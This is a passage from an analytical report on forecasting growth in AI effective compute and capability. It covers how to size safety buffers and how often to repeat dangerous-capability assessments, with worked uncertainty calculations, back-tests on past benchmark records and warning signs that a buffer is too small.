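The developer then adds a level error with a typical factor of 1.5, the value used earlier for testing triggers. Its standard deviation is ln 1.5, or 0.41. Variances add, so the total variance is 0.63² + 0.41², or 0.56, which gives a standard deviation of 0.75. The 95th percentile rises to about 22×, and the median stays the same.

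The 4× is a round figure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. The last row of the table uses 5×.

| Assumptions | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 3× a year, compute 4× a year | 3.5× | 3.5× | 3.5× |
| Ho's range, compute 4× a year | 2.3× | 6.3× | 18× |
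| The same, with level error | 1.8× | 6.3× | 22× |
| The same, with compute growing 5× a year | 2.1× | 7.1× | 24× |

The choice of distribution strongly affects the upper end. Replacing Ho's range with the three equally likely accounts would leave the median without level error at about 5×, but lower the 95th percentile from 18× to 11×. Both distributions are defensible, so a developer should report which one it used.

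### Which input matters most

Growth in training compute adds almost nothing to the uncertainty if the industry trend is a good guide. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year for that trend. The variance over six months then divides up like this:

| Input | Typical error factor over six months | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly efficiency gain | 1.9 | 0.394 | 70% |
| Level error | 1.5 | 0.164 | 29% |
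| Growth in training compute | 1.06 | 0.004 | 1% |

If the developer learned the exact rate of algorithmic progress, the 95th percentile would fall from 22× to 12×. A perfect measurement of today's model would lower it only to 18×. With these inputs, the rate error and the level error are equal when assessments are about four months apart, and the level error is larger for shorter intervals.

The 1% for training compute applies to an average over years and many companies, and one company's next training run can be far above or below the trend. The developer knows its own plans, but an outsider might think the company's training compute could grow by anything from 1× to 4× over the six months. If that is a 90% interval, compute contributes slightly more variance than the level error, and the 95th percentile rises from 22× to 26×.

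An outsider's level error can be much larger. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates progress shared by all developers from differences between companies and between individual models. On mathematics, the model-specific differences in compute efficiency span a factor of 186 between the 10th and 90th percentiles. If these differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the typical error (one standard deviation) is a factor of 7.7.

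Some of that spread probably reflects poor estimates of training compute, and some reflects companies that aimed for high mathematics scores. But an analyst who assigns a model an average multiplier, knowing only its FLOP and release date, could easily be wrong by this much. In the six-month example, the 95th percentile would exceed 200×, which is useless for setting a buffer. An outsider should therefore estimate the model's level from its test results and use FLOP only to forecast growth.

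### Errors that cancel

Errors in a and c are often related, though the example so far has treated them as independent. Researchers get most estimates of a by subtracting the part of capability growth they attribute to compute, so if they attribute too much to compute, their estimate of a will be too low.

The last step in the time-horizon estimate by Whitfill and colleagues, for example, is to subtract c, so adding c back to get the growth of effective compute cancels any error in it. With the round numbers from earlier, a + c is 2.62, or about 14× a year. The total is about 14× whether compute grew 4× a year and efficiency 3.4×, or compute grew 5× and efficiency 2.75×.

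Treating the errors in compute growth and efficiency gain as independent makes the range too wide. Suppose the total growth of 14× a year has a typical error factor of 1.5, and so does the estimate of compute growth. Subtracting compute growth from total growth gives an efficiency gain with an error factor of 1.77. Adding compute growth back as though its error were independent gives a 95th percentile for six months of 6.6×, when the correct figure is 5.2×. Setting the correlation ρ in the formula to −0.71, its value in this case, removes the excess.

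An analyst can also easily break the cancellation by accident. They might take the 3.4× efficiency gain from a study that assumed compute grew 4× a year, then update compute growth to Epoch AI's 5×. The product rises to 17× a year, although the capability data has not changed. The analyst has to recalculate the efficiency gain whenever the compute figure changes.

The errors cancel only when the forecast extrapolates the same compute trend that went into the estimate. If a developer adds its own planned compute growth instead, any error in the past compute figures remains in a with nothing to offset it, even if the plan is exact.

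An error in the response to compute doesn't cancel in the sum either, but it can cancel when growth is compared with the buffer. In the capability units used by Ho, Denain and colleagues, the frontier rises 0.55 units a year, or 0.275 in six months. Suppose a model is 0.4 units below a danger threshold. The table converts the six-month rise and the distance to the threshold into compute, using the average response and the weaker one from Llama 3.1.

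| Response to compute (k) | Growth in six months | Distance to the threshold | Share of the distance used (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.168 | 5.1× | 11× | 69% |
| 0.12 | 9.9× | 28× | 69% |

The two conversions differ greatly, but the model covers the same share of the distance to the threshold in both. If a developer measures growth and the threshold on one capability scale, it can leave out the conversion and its uncertainty. Converting both to compute and then treating the results as independent would add that uncertainty unnecessarily. The conversion can be left out only while compute and methods keep growing at their past rates. To predict the effect of a larger training run, the developer still needs k.

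### Errors that reinforce each other

Scale-dependence has the opposite effect. It makes the efficiency multiplier grow faster when compute grows faster, so a forecast that is too low for c will also be too low for a. This makes ρ positive and widens the range.

The size of this effect depends on how steeply the gain rises with compute. If the exponent of 0.39 from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* held for a developer's current methods, an unexpected doubling of training compute would multiply effective compute by 2^1.39, or 2.6. The variance from compute would be 1.39², or 1.9, times as large.

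This doesn't change the variance for the developer in the main example, whose compute growth is fixed at 4× a year. It does for the outsider who thinks compute could grow by 1× to 4× in six months, raising their 95th percentile from 26× to 30×. The 0.39 comes from tiny models, so the real effect could be much weaker, or stronger.

Both correlations can be present at once, the negative one because of how researchers estimate past growth and the positive one because of how compute and algorithms interact in future training runs. An outsider who relies on a capability trend and is also unsure about the next training run can't assume that the two correlations offset each other. Simulating the past estimate and the future run separately is safer than choosing a single ρ.

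### What large innovations do to the upper end

A bell curve fitted to the middle 80% of someone's beliefs contains little information about the extremes. In a note to the Epoch AI newsletter, Ho gives roughly a 15% chance that efficiency would improve by five orders of magnitude in a year if AI automated AI research. The bell curve fitted to Ho's interval gives such a year almost no probability. The two estimates are compatible because the 15% applies only if automation happens, but the fitted curve covers ordinary progress and not a complete change in how research works.

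The jump model from the previous section changes the upper end of the range even without automation. The table compares it with the other assumptions over six months. Every row assumes that training compute doubles and omits level error.

| Assumption about efficiency | Median growth | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Steady 3× a year | 3.5× | 3.5× |
| Jumps averaging 3× a year | 2.4× | 24× |
| Ho's range, bell curve | 6.3× | 18× |
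| Jumps averaging 10× a year | 4.8× | 58× |

Jumps lower the median and raise the 95th percentile. Even with an average of only 3× a year, the jump model implies a larger buffer than Ho's range does. The last row keeps the same three sizes of innovation but makes each about twice as frequent, so a 10× gain arrives about every three years. This rate is near the fast end of what is consistent with the historical record.

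Level error matters much less in the jump model. Adding a level error of a typical factor of 1.5 to the second row leaves the 95th percentile at about 24×, because whether a 10× innovation arrives has a far larger effect than an error of that size in today's measurement. A developer that believes in large jumps therefore gains little at that percentile from measuring its current model more accurately.

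Adding the variance of the jump model to Ho's whole range would be wrong, because part of that range may already allow for large innovations. Ho's wording suggests that the 2× to 50× range describes uncertainty about the current rate, and the main example treats it that way. If the range instead described random variation from year to year, its variance would grow in proportion to time rather than time squared. The standard deviation over six months would then be 0.89 instead of 0.63, and the 95th percentile without level error would be 27× instead of 18×.

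A simulation can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The developer draws an average rate from a distribution that reflects only its uncertainty about that rate. It then scales the frequency of the jumps to match, draws the innovations that arrive in the next six months, and multiplies the resulting efficiency gain by the growth in training compute and a random level error. After many thousands of repetitions, it reads the percentile directly from the results, without assuming a bell curve. The percentile will still depend mainly on how often the developer expects a 10× innovation.

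## Setting the buffer and the time until the next assessment

Once a developer has a range for growth, it must decide when to assess its models again and how far below a danger threshold they have to be until then. A larger buffer allows a longer interval, so the developer can fix either one and calculate the other.

### How long to wait

At a steady rate, effective compute grows by a factor of M in:

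12 × ln M / (a + c) months

As before, a and c are the natural logarithms of the yearly efficiency gain and the yearly growth in training compute. If training compute grows 4× a year, a developer reaches a 4× trigger after these times:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Months to reach 4× | If the whole rate doubles | If only efficiency progress doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 9.3 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| 3× | 6.7 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
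| 10× | 4.5 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 50× | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The third column applies to a doubling like the one METR found at Anthropic, because capability reflects both compute and methods. A developer that had assumed a 3× efficiency gain and doubled only the rate of efficiency progress would test after 4.6 months, more than a month too late.

These times assume the rate is known. Under Ho's range, which has a median of 10× a year, a developer that waits 4.5 months has a 50% chance of passing the trigger before it tests. To cut that chance to 5%, it has to test within 2.9 months, or within about two months if its measurement of today's model has a typical error factor of 1.5. By the same standard, a sixfold buffer lasts 3.1 months, close to the three-month interval in Anthropic's first policy. A six-month interval requires the 22-fold buffer calculated earlier.

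The interval has to include the time the assessment takes. If testing takes a month, a developer with a sixfold buffer must start testing again about two months after its last measurement.

A fixed interval also goes out of date when the rate of progress changes. Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, suggests that companies measure their software progress every two months and rerun safety tests more often when it speeds up. Suppose a developer assumes efficiency gains of 3× a year and schedules its next test for 6.7 months away. After two months, it expects effective compute to have grown 1.51×, but measures 1.85×. That corresponds to efficiency gains of 10× a year, so it should move the test from month 6.7 to month 4.5. Expected and measured growth differ by only about 20%, so the check works only if the measurements at the start and after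 two months share most of their errors.

### From effective compute to capability

A sixfold buffer is hard to interpret without knowing what a model with six times the effective compute could do. Epoch AI's index scores from September 2026 allow a rough conversion from compute to capability. Meta trained the models within each Llama generation below on about the same amount of data, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their parameter count.

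| Comparison | Compute ratio | Difference in index points | Points per tenfold increase | Sixfold buffer in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion to 70 billion parameters | 10× | 15.2 | 15 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion to 70 billion | 8.8× | 10.1 | 11 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion to 405 billion | 5.8× | 3.5 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

At the index's recent pace of about 14 points a year, the same sixfold buffer would last ten months by the first conversion, seven by the second and three by the third. The third conversion is based on the largest models, but its evidence is the weakest because the uncertainty intervals of its two scores overlap.

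GPT-4.5 provides another rough check. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) describes it as perhaps the only model at the time with solidly ten times more effective compute. GPT-4.5 scored 11 points above the original GPT-4 and 8 above the last version of GPT-4o. Both gains fit the middle row better than the other two rows, though the post suggests that OpenAI may not have given GPT-4.5 good reinforcement learning.

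In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt instead converts effective compute into human skill. Greenblatt guesses that a tenfold gain from better software could allow three times as many copies of a model, each running 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations better at a given profession. (Someone one standard deviation above the median is better than 84% of the profession.) Greenblatt warns that 1.2 sounds too precise and that he means a bit above 1, "with huge error bars".

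Much of the evidence comes from exams given to both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, and it scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on the SAT and 1.9 higher on AP calculus. That works out to between 0.34 and 1.9 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute. Comparisons with brain size and with the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggest 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase, but Greenblatt gives them less weight.

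Suppose a model is better than 84% of professionals at a dangerous skill, and its effective compute then grows sixfold. If skill rises by 0.34 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute, the model would reach the top 10%. At 1.2 standard deviations it would reach the top 3%, and at 1.9 the top 0.7%. A developer that set its threshold at the top 1% would have a large enough buffer in the first two cases but not in the third. A threshold based on one copy's skill also does not account for what the extra copies can do together.

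All these conversions describe averages, and performance on one task can jump while the average rises smoothly. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes 1% of its attempts. This rises to 12% at 90% per-step accuracy, 36% at 95%, and 67% at 98%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may be a real example, since its coding score rose sharply while its effective compute stayed below Anthropic's trigger.

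More recent models show similar differences between skills. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index but 170 on a version limited to mathematics. At 14 points a year, its mathematics score is more than three months ahead of its general score.

thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a biology exercise from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the results without the model, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. thezvi agrees that the model had not crossed the higher biology threshold, but complains that Anthropic did not say what result would have. Without that number, nobody can calculate how much of the buffer is left.

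The average can also make a model look more capable than it is. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the two models that topped the index in November failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real tasks from its own work.

### Whether to use effective compute at all

A developer can skip these conversions and the efficiency multiplier by extrapolating capability directly. If its best model is nine index points below the threshold and the index rises 14 points a year, the buffer lasts 7.7 months.

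Greenblatt describes a version of this that measures progress in years. If models took two years to improve from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best few researchers, five more years at the same pace would bring an improvement two and a half times as large. A developer could likewise define its buffer as the amount its models improve in nine months of ordinary progress.

Heim and Koessler also caution that effective compute tracks risk only as well as the performance measure behind it, so a figure based on loss tracks risk no more closely than training compute does. They add that combining compute and capability in one number can give the false impression that it covers every risk. They consider effective compute most suitable for use inside companies, which have the necessary data, and advise regulators not to use it for now.

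Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, goes further and doubts that compute is a good guide to risk at all. Hooker mainly criticizes laws that set a fixed FLOP threshold. One objection is that small models often beat much larger ones. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 easily outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. An efficiency multiplier is meant to correct for such differences.

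Hooker's other main objection also applies to effective compute. Scaling laws predict loss fairly well, but many abilities improve irregularly, and researchers often fit their laws to fewer than 100 models. However, Hooker distinguishes between planning the next training run and extrapolating over several orders of magnitude, and a sixfold buffer is much closer to planning the next run. Hooker recommends an index of several measures chosen for the risks in question, with extra scrutiny for the top 5% to 10% of models. That would help a regulator choose which models to examine, but it wouldn't set a buffer, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its rank.

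The main argument for effective compute is that developers can estimate it before they have a model to test. They know only the planned training compute in advance, though, and have to estimate the multiplier from smaller models. Heim and Koessler consider performance forecasts highly unreliable, but developers can still learn something from a rough forecast that they would not learn from a capability trend.

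Suppose a developer plans a run in three months with ten times the compute of its last one, and its algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year. Effective compute will rise 17.8×, which corresponds to between 6 and 19 index points under the Llama conversions. The capability trend predicts only 3.5 points, well below even the low end of that range.

Another option is to use the loss itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers agree on limits based on pre-training loss and stop at each until they can monitor their models better. On a test set from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know which, and acknowledges that nobody could have predicted the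 loss at which the earlier ones would appear.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss had been falling by 0.022 a year but has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

Converting that fall into effective compute requires knowing the irreducible loss, which Pachocki says OpenAI does not know. Suppose the reducible part of the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.1. The fall from 0.76 to 0.70 is then equivalent to multiplying compute by 2.3 if the irreducible loss is zero, but by 14 if it is 0.5.

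A buffer based only on pre-training loss would also have failed badly recently. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, OpenAI's score on the capability index rose 27 points, mostly through post-training and reasoning.

A capability trend is the better basis for a buffer over an ordinary interval because it needs fewer doubtful conversions. Effective compute is more useful as a second check before an unusually large run or a major change in methods. If the two give different dates for the next assessment, the developer should use the earlier one.

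### Testing a buffer on past releases

A developer can check its forecasts against models that already exist. It fits a line to past records, predicts the next record, adds that record to the data and repeats. Epoch AI used a similar method to compare trend shapes.

The table does this for Epoch AI's index, starting with the first five records set by reasoning models. The upper limit is the score that the next record has a 5% chance of exceeding if scores are normally distributed around a straight line.

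| Next record | Predicted score | Upper limit | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.5 | 154.5 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 152.6 | 155.8 | 150.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 153.1 | 156.3 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 153.9 | 156.6 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 156.2 | 158.8 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 157.2 | 159.5 | 158.6 |
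| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 159.4 | 161.7 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 161.8 | 164.3 | 162.5 |

GPT-5.5 Pro exceeded its limit by 0.05 points. This was the only miss in eight, which is compatible with a 5% miss rate. But four of the last five records were clearly above the prediction and none was clearly below it, which suggests that the line was becoming too shallow.

This test is too easy for a six-month buffer, because each record came within about two months of the previous one. A harder test starts at each record and measures how much the best score rose over the next six months. The data cover ten such periods, with rises between 3.2 and 8.7 points. A seven-point buffer, half of the yearly trend, would have been too small in three of them, while a nine-point buffer would have been large enough in all ten.

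The ten periods are weaker evidence for a nine-point buffer than they seem, because they overlap and cover less than two years. They amount to fewer than four separate six-month tests, and even a buffer that failed half the time would have about a 6% chance of passing four in a row. Showing with 95% confidence that a buffer fails less than 5% of the time would take 59 separate six-month periods without a miss, or nearly 30 years.

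All the scores in such a test have to come from one version of the index, because Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results arrive. Gemini 3 Pro's score is 154.0 in Epoch AI's earlier data and 153.1 in the September 2026 version. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it had 166 by late October. GPT-6 Astra's score went from 166 to 169.

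These changes affect how surprising the latest record looks. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous best. The September trend had predicted 168.0 for that date, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1, so the new score seems to be at the upper limit. If it includes the same upward shift of two or three points as the other two models' scores, it would be about 171 or 172 on the September scale, well inside the interval.

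The rise since Claude Fable 5 in June would then be 8.5 to 9.5 points in five months, instead of 11.5. Even a rise of 8.5 points would have used up nearly all of a nine-point buffer before the next six-monthly test.

Using one version also makes the test slightly unrealistic. The September scores for 2025 models draw on benchmark results that nobody had in 2025, so a company forecasting at the time would have had less accurate data. A company can avoid this by saving each forecast with the scores it used and checking it later. The company should also use its own models, including unreleased ones, because the industry record combines several companies' progress.

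### Signs that a buffer is too small

Several signs can appear before a model crosses a threshold:

- **Forecast errors on one side.** New models keep scoring above the prediction, even if none exceeds the upper limit. The developer should refit the trend to recent models and test sooner.
- **A surprise on a dangerous task.** A model beats the score that the developer predicted for it on a dangerous-capability test, although its general index is on trend. That skill needs its own, larger buffer.
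- **An unusual training run.** The next run is much larger than the trend implies, or it uses a method whose multiplier rises with scale. The developer should plan extra tests during the run.
- **Tests that are too easy.** The best model gets nearly everything right, so its score becomes uncertain. Testing more often won't help until the developer has harder tests.
- **Late results.** Staff are already using the next model when the assessment of the last one finishes. The buffer has to cover this delay as well.
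- **Much faster software progress.** Davidson's warning sign is three years' worth of progress, at the 2020–2023 pace, within 18 months. For a company that used to halve its compute requirements every year, that means an eightfold reduction.

Davidson would have a company pause if it saw this last sign and AI was plausibly the cause, unless it already had strong protections. The long period is meant to prevent false alarms from a lucky run of discoveries. If AI is very likely the cause, Davidson would accept a year's worth of progress in six months as enough reason to pause.

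In the jump model with an average gain of 3× a year, measuring over a longer period makes false alarms less likely. By luck alone, an 18-month period has about a 13% chance of containing three years' worth of progress, while the chance that at least one of its three six-month periods contains a year's worth is about 32%. A developer could therefore bring an assessment forward when six months contain a year's worth of progress, since a false alarm would lead only to some extra testing, and pause only when 18 months contain three years' worth.
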